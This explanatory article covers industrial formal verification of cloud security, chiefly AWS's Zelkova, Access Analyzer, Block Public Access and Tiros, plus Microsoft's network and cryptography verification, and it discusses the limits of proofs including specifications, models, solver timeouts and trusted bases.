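# What industrial provable-security programs show about the limits of formal guarantees for AI

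## What is a proof about a computer system, and who has used them at cloud scale?

Formal verification means proving that a system, as described mathematically, has a stated property. Automated reasoning software uses logic to prove or disprove that the property holds in every possible case. Chip designers have long worked this way, and large cloud companies have adopted the method over roughly the past decade. They now run it billions of times a day to check who can read a customer's files, which machines can reach each other, and whether encryption code computes what its published standard specifies. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), markets its work in this area as "provable security". Amazon and others are now trying to extend the method to generative AI, to check outputs such as a chatbot's advice on zoning rules or actions such as an AI agent's transfer out of a bank account.

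The idea is much older than computers. In a 2019 interview with AWS, Byron Cook, the logician who founded Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group, cited Euclid as an early practitioner. Euclid's proof of the Pythagorean theorem holds for every right-angled triangle, without anyone having to measure them. A verification tool is meant to prove the same kind of statement about every configuration a program might reach.

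### Testing and proof on a two-rule policy

Take a file of salaries and an access policy, which is a set of rules that says who may do what to which resource. This policy has two rules:

1. Allow any request that comes from the office network.
2. Deny any request from an account whose name begins with "ext-", the company's mark for outside contractors.

A request gets through if an allow rule matches it and no deny rule does. A tester tries a staff account and a contractor account, each from the office and from home. Only the staff account in the office gets in, as the company wants. But these four tests cover very few of the possible requests. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible names of twenty lower-case letters alone, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 600 billion years.

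A proof works from the rules instead. Together, the rules allow a request exactly when it comes from the office and its account name does not begin with "ext-". Suppose the company claims that no contractor account can read the file. To violate that claim, a request would have to be allowed even though its account name begins with "ext-". That contradicts the rules, so no account name can produce a violation.

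Suppose the company makes a stricter claim, that only staff can read the file, and staff account names begin with "staff-". A request would violate this claim if it came from the office network and the account name began with neither prefix. The account "guest" on that network meets both conditions, so the claim is false, and logicians call "guest" a counterexample. All four tests passed because nobody had thought to test a visitor's account.

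### What a proof rests on

The specification is the precise statement of what is to be proved. Both claims about the salary file are precise, but only the stricter one is what the company meant. If the company had proved only the weaker claim, the proof would have been correct, but visitors would still have been able to read the salaries.

The model is the mathematical description of the system that the proof is about. The salary model assumes that every contractor's account begins with "ext-". If someone in personnel forgets the prefix once, a contractor can open the file even though the proof is still correct. De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe a similar error in a program that searches a sorted list. The program finds the midpoint between two positions by adding them and halving the sum. In ordinary arithmetic, the midpoint of two valid positions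 is always valid. But many programming languages store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2³¹ − 1. If both positions are 2³⁰, their sum wraps round to a negative number and the program reads outside the list. An attempted proof would find this bug only if its model used 32-bit arithmetic.

The checker, the program that decides whether a proof is valid, can have bugs of its own. One remedy is to keep the part that must be trusted small. Lean, a widely used proof language, passes every proof through a compact kernel, and according to the Lean project, developers need to trust only that kernel. The same design makes it safe to let an unreliable author write the proof. In Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026), AI agents draft proofs about the company's encryption library and Lean accepts or rejects them. People still have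 to review what the theorems state.

A proof also relies on things it does not prove, such as the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the processor, the equipment that labels a request as coming from the office, and employees not emailing the file to a friend. Verification engineers call these the proof's trusted base, which also includes the proof checker and the specification. It is often hard for an outsider to find out how large the trusted base is in a given case. Microsoft's SymCrypt team generates a page for each verified function that lists its preconditions, the models it takes on trust and the remaining assumptions, so that a programmer who cannot read Lean can still object that a precondition is wrong.

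### Soundness, false alarms and no answer

A checker is sound if everything it reports as proved holds in the model. A sound checker can still raise false alarms. For example, a tool that reads only the allow rule of the salary policy and ignores the deny rule will overestimate who can read the file. If it reports that nobody can read the file from home, it is right, because the deny rule can only shrink the set of readers. But it may also warn incorrectly that a contractor in the office can read the file. Tool builders often accept such false alarms because an overestimate is easier to compute and errs on the safe side.

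An overestimate stops being useful when it is too loose. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry point out that a loose description of the environment has worked well for device drivers, which interact with the rest of the machine through a well-defined interface. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they expect the same approach to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

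Many of the cloud tools rely on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be made true. *Network Verification* (Bjørner, 2016) gives a small example. Given the constraints x² + y² < 1 and xy > 0.1, the solver returns x = 1/8, y = 7/8. If we change the second constraint to xy > 1, no values work, and the solver reports the formula as unsatisfiable. To prove a claim about a system, a tool gives the solver a model of the system and the negation of the claim. Any solution is a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that the claim holds.

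The solver handles pure logic and specialist knowledge, such as arithmetic, in separate components. De Moura and Bjørner use the example formula "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5". The logic component first ignores the arithmetic and treats "a is at least 3" and "a is at least 5" as two unrelated true-or-false variables. Making the first false and the second true would satisfy the formula. The arithmetic component rules this out, since no number is at least 5 but below 3, and adds that fact to the formula as a new constraint. No combination of values is then left, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

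Sometimes the solver returns no answer. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, and every known method has a running time that grows exponentially in the worst case. Solvers do far better on many practical problems, and by 2011 they could handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of switches. But according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholar solves century-old problem with automated reasoning*, one can devise problems that all the computers in the world could not solve in the lifetime of the universe. Some richer questions, such as whether an arbitrary program eventually halts, are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every instance of them.

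A solver's speed is also hard to predict. Clark Barrett, the Stanford professor behind the solver cvc5, says in Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* that a change to the solver's code makes it do better about 80 percent of the time and worse the other 20. A sound tool that runs out of time cannot report "safe", so a slow solver used to block unsafe access can shut out an authorized user.

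### Two meanings of "provable security"

Cryptographers used the phrase "provable security" before Amazon did, to mean a proof that breaking a scheme is as hard as solving a known problem, such as factoring large integers. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, list what such a proof needs: an exact description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker's goal and powers, explicit assumptions about which problems are hard, and an argument that a successful attacker would refute one of those assumptions. The argument is usually a reduction, which treats the attacker as a subroutine and shows how to solve the hard problem by calling it. If someone found a fast way to factor, a proof that assumes factoring is hard would still be valid, but it would no longer guarantee security. Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call these results "arguments", and they regard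 "provable security" as an oxymoron if "proof" has its strict mathematical sense.

Their best example is Bluetooth pairing. Each device sends the other a point (x, y) on a curve, and both use these points to compute a shared secret key. Both screens then show a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. Yehuda Lindell published a proof of security for this procedure in 2009. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The protocol Lindell analyzed differed slightly from the one in people's phones. His model computed the six digits from the whole point, which it treated as a single abstract object, whereas real devices used only x. An attacker who could alter messages in transit could therefore replace y with zero without changing the digits. A quarter of the time, both devices would then compute a key of zero,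 which the attacker also knew.

Amazon uses the label more broadly and loosely. AWS's *Provable security* applies it to tools that use logic to answer questions about a customer's infrastructure, and also to "thought leadership" and a community of experts. A typical result concerns a configuration or a piece of code, for example that no member of the public can read a given storage folder, and involves no reduction to a hard problem. The product list also includes a differential-privacy feature, which provides a different kind of guarantee by limiting what published statistics can reveal about one person. Because the label indicates only that mathematics is used somewhere, customers have to look at each product to learn which property it guarantees.

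Both kinds of proof can apply to the same software. *CatCrypt* (Spitters, 2026) presents machine-checked security theorems for 172 cryptographic protocols and constructions. For 110 of them, a toolchain links the theorem to reference code in the programming language Rust.

### The programs

In 2011, before AWS had a group for this work, its engineers began using formal specification and model checking on difficult design problems (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015). Model checking systematically explores the states a design can reach. Cook joined Amazon in December 2014, according to his TWIML AI profile, and AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018) reported that his group had more than twenty people by October 2018. In 2019, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, presented two of the group's tools to customers in All Things Distributed's *Proving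 security at scale with automated reasoning*. Zelkova analyses access policies, and Tiros maps network connections. The solver cvc5 alone now handles about a billion calls a day at AWS.

Amazon has also applied the method to its own code. The engine that decides whether to grant each request to AWS runs a billion times a second. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* describes how engineers spent four years rebuilding it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They deployed the new engine in 2024. It behaves like the old one and gave customers a threefold gain in performance.

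Proof is only part of what AWS does to get its systems right. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe random test inputs, simulation and deliberate fault injection as prominent methods, with full proof reserved for critical security boundaries such as authorisation and the separation of virtual machines. AWS uses testing at these boundaries too. For Cedar, an authorisation policy language that AWS introduced in 2023, the team proved security properties of a Dafny implementation and then tested the Rust version meant for production against it.

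Microsoft applied the method to its networks. In 2011 Karthick Jayaraman, newly hired at its cloud service Azure, maintained the rules that determine which traffic may enter and leave a network. According to Microsoft Research (2018), a chance meeting with Nikolaj Bjørner, who works on the SMT solver Z3, led the two to write SecGuru, which replaced manual review of changes to those rules. Azure has used it since 2013. A later tool, RCDC, checks the tables routers use to forward traffic. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) explains that RCDC runs local checks in parallel and needs no snapshot of the whole network. Microsoft Research's *Network verification* puts its load at more than five billion Z3 queries a day.

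Microsoft's work on cryptography began separately in 2016, when Microsoft Research started Project Everest with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. Ahman and colleagues have since reviewed the project's successes and failures. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would verify new Rust code in SymCrypt, the library that supplies cryptography to Windows and Azure. The first complete proofs cover SHA-3, a standard for computing digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The code is already in preview builds of Windows.

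Other companies have used proofs for particular parts of their systems. In 2020, Alibaba published Hoyan, a verifier for the router configurations of its global network. Google's BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in the Chrome browser, has included arithmetic code with machine-checked proofs since 2018. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, described in 2024 how it verifies the policies that determine its answers to domain-name lookups.

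For each of these systems, somebody could write down exactly what correct behaviour is. That took effort even for access policies. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Cook recalls how hard it was to settle the details of what AWS's own policies mean. He names the three biggest challenges for reliable AI: translating natural language into logic, agreeing on the rules, and the difficulty of the computation. Seshia and colleagues had raised a more basic problem in 2017. A program that picks out pedestrians in a camera image has an obvious purpose, but it is far from clear how to specify it, and a trained neural network is much harder to model than a program in C. Which conditions made the cloud proofs usable, and does generative AI meet them?

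## How is it proved who can reach data in the cloud?

Access policies suit proof unusually well. The language AWS customers write them in has no loops, so whether a policy grants a request depends only on the policy's text and the request's details. AWS's tool Zelkova translates that text into a logical formula and passes it to SMT solvers, as Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explained in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018).

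### From policy to formula

An AWS policy is a list of statements in any order. Each statement either allows or denies. It names the principals it applies to (users, accounts or services), the actions, the resources and, optionally, further conditions such as the network a request comes from. As with the salary file, a request needs a matching allow statement and no matching deny statement. If a policy has allow statements A₁, A₂, … and deny statements D₁, D₂, …, it grants a request exactly when this formula is true:

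(A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

Each letter stands for a smaller formula, which is true when the statement lists the request's principal, action and resource, and the request meets the statement's conditions.

Backes and colleagues use a university course folder as their example. A strict policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A loose policy lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Write p for the principal and r for the file, and leave out the action, which is always "read":

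- Strict: (p = students and r = exam) or (p = assistants and (r = exam or r = answers))
- Loose: (r is in the folder) and not (p = students and r = answers)

Zelkova's basic operation is to check whether one policy is at most as permissive as another. To compare these two, it uses solvers to search for a request that satisfies "strict and not loose". There is none, so the loose policy grants everything that the strict one does. Many requests satisfy "loose and not strict". For example, the loose policy lets a student read the class roster. It was presumably meant to protect the answers, but its deny statement covers only students, so a stranger with no connection to the university can read them.

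A security requirement takes the same form. Suppose the university wants people to read these files only from its own private network, which AWS calls a virtual private cloud, or VPC. An administrator writes the requirement as a boundary policy, the most permissive policy she would accept. It lets anyone read from inside the VPC and take any other action from any location. The second permission keeps uploads and other unrelated actions from counting as violations. Zelkova then searches for a request that the real policy allows but the boundary policy does not. Any such request must be a read from outside the VPC. If the solvers prove that none exists, the requirement holds for every possible request.

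AWS also supplies ready-made properties, such as "the whole world can write to this queue". Before Zelkova, some customers scanned their policies for suspicious patterns such as a stray wildcard. Backes and colleagues give two policies that would be hard to tell apart this way. Both let anyone send a message to a queue if the message's source is "mytopic", but one adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, which changes its meaning to "if the request names a source, the source is mytopic". A request that names no source meets that condition, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova flags the policy with the prefix and passes the other.

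### Wildcards and speed

Zelkova's formulas use four of the theories that SMT solvers support: strings, regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings), bit vectors and integer comparisons. Account names and file names are strings. An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind of internet address, is a vector of 32 bits. In the range 11.22.33.0/24, the "/24" means all addresses share their first 24 bits. The other eight bits can take any value, which makes 256 addresses. The formula masks those eight bits and compares the rest. A solver can then prove, for example, that every address in 11.22.33.0/24 also lies in the wider range 11.22.0.0/16.

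Most of the difficulty comes from wildcards. In a policy, * stands for any run of characters and ? for exactly one. Zelkova translates simple patterns directly, so that "cs2*/Exam*" becomes "begins with cs2 and contains /Exam". If the pattern is "ab*bc", which becomes "begins with ab and ends with bc", the formula also has to exclude the string "abc", because it passes both tests with a single b while the pattern requires two. Patterns with a ? or with more than two asterisks need full regular expressions.

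To see why this gets hard, suppose a string must match ten patterns at once, each twenty characters long. A solver can build the string one character at a time and track its position in each pattern. There are up to 21¹⁰ combinations of positions, or about 17 trillion. The search needs little memory, since it only has to remember the current combination, but it may take exponentially long. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Wildcards make the policy question PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in the class, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all of them.

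Real policies rarely come near the worst case. On one million randomly chosen questions, Zelkova answered 99 percent in less than 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and build the formula. But general-purpose solvers could not answer some small questions, such as whether any string matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". The answer is no, because every string that matches the first pattern also matches the second, but neither Z3 nor CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5) could return it. AWS therefore wrote an extension of Z3 that converts patterns into finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time, for which such questions are always decidable. In a sample of two million checks, the extension was the fastest solver only 525 times. At that rate, many millions of checks a day still include thousands of such cases.

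### Asking who has access

In this form, Zelkova needs someone to pose the questions. A security engineer must work out what access is acceptable and express it as a boundary policy. She gets back only a yes or a no, which does not tell her whether she wrote down the right requirement. AWS concluded that most customers would never do this work.

The software now determines who has access, rather than whether a policy is correct. It produces findings, which a person reviews and accepts or rejects. *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, a 2020 talk by Gacek, described this as an inversion of ordinary verification, because the service discovers the security properties and customers then say which ones they intended.

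Listing every request that a policy grants would be hopeless, since there are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers alone. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (2020), show how to summarise them. Their example policy has three statements:

1. Allow requests from the networks vpc-a and vpc-b.
2. Allow requests from the organization o-2.
3. Deny requests from vpc-b unless they come from the organization o-1.

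The policy names two networks and two organizations, so it treats all other networks alike and all other organizations alike. That leaves nine kinds of request, and Zelkova can settle each with one question:

| Request comes from | o-1 | o-2 | any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | granted | granted | granted |
| vpc-b | granted | refused | refused |
| any other network | refused | granted | refused |

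Three of the five granted cells, those in the top row, can be reported as a single fact, that requests from vpc-a are granted regardless of who sends them. The table also grows quickly as fields are added, and a policy that restricts ten fields with three possible values each would need 59,049 cells.

The stratified method starts with the broadest description and narrows it only where necessary, so it doesn't have to fill in the whole table. For each description, Zelkova checks whether the policy grants some request that no narrower description covers.

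1. The search starts with "any network, any organization". The only requests that no narrower description covers come from an unnamed network and an unnamed organization, the bottom right cell, and the policy refuses them. The description is too broad, so the algorithm splits it into four: vpc-a, vpc-b, o-1 and o-2, each with the other field left open.
2. For vpc-a, the policy grants requests even from unnamed organizations, so "from vpc-a" becomes a finding. For o-2, it grants requests even from unnamed networks, so "from o-2" becomes a finding too. The descriptions vpc-b and o-1 both fail the test, and the algorithm narrows them further.
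3. Among the narrower descriptions, only "from vpc-b and o-1" is not already inside a finding. The policy grants such requests, and this is the last finding.

The customer therefore sees that the policy allows requests that come from vpc-a, from o-2, or from both vpc-b and o-1. Finding this took six questions instead of nine.

These findings are sound because together they cover every granted cell. They are not fully precise, because "from o-2" also covers a request that o-2 sends from vpc-b, which the policy refuses. An exact version would read "from o-2 and not from vpc-b", but AWS left negations out because they make findings harder to judge. This imprecision is safe for an engineer reviewing access, since by approving all three findings she approves everything the policy grants, plus a little that it does not. But the same list can't show that a partner in o-2 can get in from every network,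 because a finding guarantees only that some of the requests it describes succeed.

In a 2020 paper, Backes and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops, that its findings together cover the whole policy, and that no finding is redundant or could be narrowed without losing a granted request. They also ran it on 165 of the more complicated policies in a random sample of those in use, some as long as 810 lines. The algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for all but one policy, which took 2.3 seconds.

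Other researchers want more exact summaries. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a tool that builds an automaton accepting exactly the requests a policy allows and converts it into a regular expression. A language model then shortens the expression, and a counting procedure measures how closely the short version matches the exact one. If the match is too poor, the tool uses the exact version. On the paper's similarity measure, the summaries scored 2.7 times as high as those of an SMT-based baseline. In the user study, participants who reviewed policy changes with the tool got 93 percent right on the hardest task, against 39 percent with only the raw policy. The low score without the tool is a good reason to give reviewers some kind of summary, even an imprecise one. Language models on their own were also often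 wrong. Given a policy and twenty requests, half of which it allowed, the reasoning models in the study predicted between 59 and 68 percent of the decisions correctly, where guessing at random would get 50. Those models are old by now, and the best was Grok 3.

### The zone of trust

Even a short list of findings wastes people's time if most of them describe intended access, so AWS needed a default rule for which access deserves a person's attention. Its engineers say it took a couple of years to settle on one. The resulting service, IAM Access Analyzer, launched on December 2, 2019 (IAM, for Identity and Access Management, is the AWS system that controls access). A customer turns it on with one click, which sets a "zone of trust" covering either a single AWS account or a whole organization. The service treats access by users inside the zone as safe. If anyone outside the zone can reach a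 resource, it reports a finding that lists the resource, the outsider and the permissions in the usual terms of access policies. The customer archives the finding if the access is intended, or follows a link to the policy and changes it. If the change removes the access, the service marks the finding as resolved.

The service still relies on a specification, roughly "nobody outside my zone has access except those I have approved". AWS wrote the general part once for everybody, and each customer supplies the exceptions by reacting to concrete cases. This is much easier than writing rules in advance, but it means the service can reveal only unapproved access from outside the zone. In the original design, the service reported nothing if an intern could read the payroll from inside the company's own account. In *Model Checking Access Control Policies*, Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu (2023) similarly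 complain that administrators have little control over which security requirements cloud providers' built-in tools can verify. They propose that administrators write their own properties in temporal logic, an approach they tried on Google's cloud. AWS had already observed that very few of its users would write such properties.

Access Analyzer also runs its proofs repeatedly, whereas most verification projects prove something once. It repeats its analysis whenever a customer adds or edits a policy, and periodically rechecks all policies in case it missed a change. Over five years, the load on Zelkova grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion. These are calls, not policies, and even the nine-cell example above takes six. Still, this growth was possible only because nobody had to write anything before the first answer appeared.

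### When the solver runs out of time

Access Analyzer reports access that already exists, while S3 Block Public Access uses the same engine to prevent public access. S3, AWS's storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. Customers can apply the feature to one bucket, an account or a whole organization. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) reported that the feature analysed millions of policies a day. According to AWS's security guidance page *ACCT.08*, it is on by default for buckets created since April 28, 2023, but customers have to enable it themselves on older ones.

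According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, two of the four Block Public Access settings depend on analysing bucket policies. BlockPublicPolicy makes S3 reject a new bucket policy that allows public access. RestrictPublicBuckets leaves a public policy in place but limits the bucket to authorized users in the owner's account and to AWS's own services. This can also block access that isn't public. For example, if a policy lets a partner company's account read a bucket and somebody adds a statement that opens the bucket to everyone, S3 blocks the partner as well as the public, because one public statement makes the whole policy public.

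These decisions have a time limit because a customer who saves a new policy has to wait for the result. Zelkova sends each question to several solvers at once, called a portfolio, and uses the first answer it gets. The solvers search differently, so a question that stalls one is often easy for another. If no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown", and Block Public Access treats the bucket as public.

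A sound tool must treat a policy as public when it can't prove otherwise, but this can shut out people who are entitled to access. Suppose a solver proved in a few seconds last month that a bucket was not public, but can no longer finish the proof after an upgrade. Nobody has changed the policy, but S3 now treats it as public and cuts off the partner. AWS's engineers also considered household devices. If a smart lock depends on such a check, a timeout could keep its owner out of the house.

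AWS met this problem when it tried to replace the solver CVC4 with cvc5. Its engineers ran about 15,000 of the slower Zelkova queries through both, with a limit of 30 seconds. An early version of cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve. The engineers traced certain timeouts to a problem in cvc5 and fixed it, but CVC4 remained twice as fast on many of the queries that it finished in about a second. Even one customer losing access would have been unacceptable, so AWS kept CVC4 and added a later version of cvc5 beside it. The next release of cvc5 again did better on some queries and worse on others. In another experiment, the engineers reordered the parts of each formula and renamed its variables. These changes cannot affect the answer, but cvc5 timed out on several queries that it had solved before.

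Keeping a large portfolio means that AWS has to fix bugs in old solver versions it would otherwise have retired. And because AWS uses the first answer it gets, a single solver that is fast and wrong is enough to produce a wrong result. If a solver returns a request that should get through, a program can check the answer by plugging the request into the formula, but if the answer is that no such request exists, there is nothing to plug in, and the only safeguard is a proof that a separate program can check. cvc5 was attractive partly because it can generate such proofs, but generating them takes time, and the deadline leaves little of it.

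By 2024, Block Public Access had a three-second limit for checking a policy. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on 700,000 randomly chosen policies that mention internet addresses, using a portfolio of CVC4, cvc5, Z3 and a newer solver, nfa2sat. The better of the paper's two methods timed out on seven policies. At that rate, about ten policies in a million would be treated as public only because the check ran out of time.

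### What counts as public

These methods establish whether a policy meets AWS's definition of "public", but the definition is itself a specification that nobody can prove right. According to D'Antoni and colleagues, it had to be mathematically precise and match what customers understand by the word. It also could not require further information from the customer, because Block Public Access is supposed to work with one click.

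AWS cannot ask customers whom they trust, so it infers this from their bucket policies. S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values of certain kinds, such as a particular account, organization or private network. Requiring the network "vpc-91237329" is enough, but requiring "vpc-*" is not, because anyone can set up a network whose name begins that way.

A policy can therefore have many conditions and still be public. AWS illustrates this with an arbitrary person called John Q. Public and a policy that requires a user named Alice, a certain department tag, membership of some AWS organization, two-factor authentication, a secure connection and the address 10.20.30.40. John can create a user named Alice in his own account, give her the tag, set up an organization, turn on two-factor authentication, and assign that address to a machine in his own private network. The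 policy is public because he can meet every condition himself.

The inference can also miss unintended access. A customer who mistypes an account number has still named a fixed account, and Block Public Access cannot detect that it belongs to a stranger. Access Analyzer would report the access because the account is outside the zone of trust, but a person would then have to notice the mistake.

AWS could accept whatever trusted accounts or networks a policy named, because a policy usually names only a few out of an enormous number of possible ones. That rule did not work for internet addresses, because a policy can name ranges that together cover the entire internet. Yet AWS could not treat every long list of addresses as public, because some companies own very large blocks. D'Antoni and colleagues give 19.0.0.0/8 as an example. After talking to customers, AWS set the limit at the size of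 one such block, a figure its S3 documentation confirms. Ranges broader than /8 count as public, except those reserved for private networks.

A /8 range fixes eight of the 32 bits in an IPv4 address, which leaves 2²⁴ or 16,777,216 possible addresses, one in every 256. A policy that lets anyone at any of those addresses read a bucket counts as "not public". For IPv6, the newer system with 128-bit addresses, the documented limit is /32, a range of 2⁹⁶ or about 8 × 10²⁸ addresses.

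These numbers are reasonable if the block belongs to the customer, as the rule assumes, but much less reasonable if an internet provider assigns the block's addresses to millions of households. The check counts addresses without any information about who uses them. "Not public" is therefore a weaker guarantee than many people would assume, and more careful solvers would not strengthen it.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each range or to the total. AWS's documentation describes it in terms of the breadth of a range, but if S3 judged each range separately, 256 /8 ranges would cover all of IPv4 without any one of them being too broad. D'Antoni and colleagues' check counts the total. This is difficult because SMT solvers are good at finding one solution but bad at counting solutions, and trying 16.8 million addresses one by one within three seconds is infeasible.

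Their solution is to sort addresses into groups that the policy cannot tell apart. One of their examples lets a user named Alice in from 14.0.0.0/7, lets a user named Bob in from 20.0.0.0/7, and denies everyone in 14.0.0.0/8. (The user names do not restrict anything, for the reason John Q. Public has shown.) The policy treats all addresses within each of these groups alike:

- 14.0.0.0/8, with 16,777,216 addresses, which the deny statement blocks
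- 15.0.0.0/8, the other half of Alice's range, with 16,777,216 addresses
- 20.0.0.0/7, Bob's range, with 33,554,432 addresses

The solver tries only one address from each group and adds up the sizes of the groups that are allowed access. The total is 50,331,648, three times the limit, so the policy is public. Another version avoids the addition, which nfa2sat cannot handle, by working out beforehand which combinations of groups would exceed the limit. It timed out seven times, compared with thirteen for the version with arithmetic. Both took eight milliseconds on average.

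Two AWS tools can give different answers about whether the same bucket is public. If a policy grants everyone an action that S3 does not support, Block Public Access treats the bucket as public in case S3 later supports the action, but Access Analyzer may not treat it as public. AWS describes such cases as rare and advises customers to delete the unsupported action from the policy.

### Many policies, one decision

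Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but whether a request is allowed often depends on several. A company can attach one policy to a bucket, another to the employee who wants to read it, and others to the organization. AWS warns in its S3 documentation that customers who enable Block Public Access should still inspect the policies attached to users and encryption keys.

Working out the combined effect is harder than it looks. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, use a role called Ace in account 111 that tries to read a bucket called Photo in account 222. (A role is an identity that a person or program can take on.) They compare three situations:

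| Bucket's policy | Ace's own policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| allows account 111 | none | refused |
| none | allows reading Photo | refused |
| allows account 111 | allows reading Photo | granted |

Running Zelkova on each policy separately and combining the results with "and" can give the wrong answer about whether AWS grants a request. In the bottom row, the bucket's policy names account 111 but does not mention Ace, so analysed alone it does not allow Ace anything. The engine still grants the request, because the bucket's owner has trusted account 111 and that account's administrator has passed the permission on to Ace. A tool that combined the separate results would report that Ace has no access when Ace does, which is the dangerous kind of error. Analysis of the bucket's policy alone can also make the opposite error, reporting access that does not exist, if that policy allows a role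 in the same account but the role's own policy explicitly denies the request.

The missing piece is delegation. In simplified form, the engine refuses a request like Ace's if any policy explicitly denies it. Otherwise, it grants the request if Ace's own policy allows it and the bucket's policy allows either Ace or Ace's account. Barnett and colleagues used a small special-purpose language to write rules of this kind for all the policy types. Their tool runs Zelkova on each policy and can run it twice on the same policy, in this case once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. They designed the rules so that each line corresponds to a line in the engine's code, and a translator turns the rules into a single formula for the solvers.

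A proof about this formula applies to the engine only as far as the two match. To test the match, Barnett and colleagues generated about 1,500 cases and ran each through both their model and the engine, which agreed every time. The cases covered the possible combinations of policy types and of what each policy decides, but did not vary the many ways a single policy can come to allow or deny something. For that, the researchers rely on Zelkova's more than seven years in production.

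They ran the same cases through another program, which they had written from AWS's public documentation. It predicted the wrong decision in two edge cases. One combined a policy that caps a user's permissions with NotPrincipal, a rarely used element that applies a statement to everyone except those it lists. Anyone who had carefully followed the published rules would have made the same mistake, and AWS has since changed the documentation.

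The combined analysis is slower than Zelkova's original checks, but 99 percent of a million requests finished within 349 milliseconds. Amazon uses it to find everyone who could reach stored payment and health records, and to check that a proposed change to an organization-wide policy neither allows forbidden access nor blocks access that applications need. In 2025 it was still an internal service, and AWS was building tools on it to let customers audit access across their own accounts.

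## How is a network configuration checked, and does the model match the network?

Even if Zelkova proves that a policy grants strangers no permissions, a stranger might still be able to connect to the machine that runs the database and attack its software. Whether they can connect depends on the network's firewalls, the route tables that determine where a packet goes next, and the gateways that join a private network to the internet. AWS's tool Tiros translates these settings into logic and answers queries about them without sending any packets.

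### From routes and firewalls to a formula

Backes, Bayless and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, use the example of a group of web servers with a route to the internet and a group of database servers with only local routes. A simplified variant has three parts:

- The internet gateway delivers packets from outside to the web server and to no other machine.
- The web server has the address 10.0.0.5. Its firewall admits web traffic on port 443 and remote logins, which use a protocol called SSH, on port 22.
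- The database has the address 10.0.1.5. Its firewall admits SSH from the web server and nothing else.

Tiros describes the network as a graph. The nodes are the parts, and each edge is a possible hop from one part to the next. An edge is also a variable, which is true if the packet can make that hop. The packet is a string of unknown bits: 8 for the protocol, 32 each for the source and destination addresses, and 16 each for the source and destination ports. These 104 bits allow about 2 × 10³¹ different packets. Constraints link the edges to the bits:

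- If "gateway to web server" is true, the destination is 10.0.0.5 and the destination port is 443 or 22.
- If "web server to database" is true, the source is 10.0.0.5, the destination is 10.0.1.5 and the destination port is 22.

The solver looks for a packet that can travel from the internet to the database. The only path runs through the web server, so the packet's destination would have to be 10.0.0.5 and 10.0.1.5 at once. The formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that no packet from the internet can reach the database.

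An intruder could still log in to the web server over SSH and open a second connection from there to the database, since the firewalls allow both. Tiros has a recursive rule for such chains. One machine can "tunnel" to another if it can open an SSH connection to it directly, or if it can tunnel to a third machine that can open one. If we apply the same rule to machines outside the network, the internet can reach the database. Both answers are correct, so the administrator has to know whether she is asking about direct connections or chains.

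Tiros combines a snapshot of a customer's machines, routes and firewalls with rules that describe AWS's networking features. The rules are the same for every customer, and one version of Tiros has more than 240 of them. Backes and colleagues translated all of this for three kinds of solver. One of these, the theorem prover Vampire, was too slow. The other two are Soufflé, which derives every fact that follows from a set of rules, and MonoSAT, an SMT solver with a built-in theory of paths through graphs. On 10,000 customer networks from December 2018, MonoSAT took a median of 1.39 seconds and at most 2.6, while Soufflé took a median of 5.1 seconds and at most 45.1. A 2019 All Things Distributed post for customers described Tiros as doing its work "in milliseconds", but the fastest of these runs took 800 milliseconds.

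Neither solver was always better on larger, artificial networks. MonoSAT could usually list every open path from the internet into a network of 100,000 machines, which Soufflé never could. But on one design with 10,000 machines, MonoSAT took almost an hour and Soufflé took 81 seconds. That network had a vast number of distinct paths, and MonoSAT needs a separate solver call for each.

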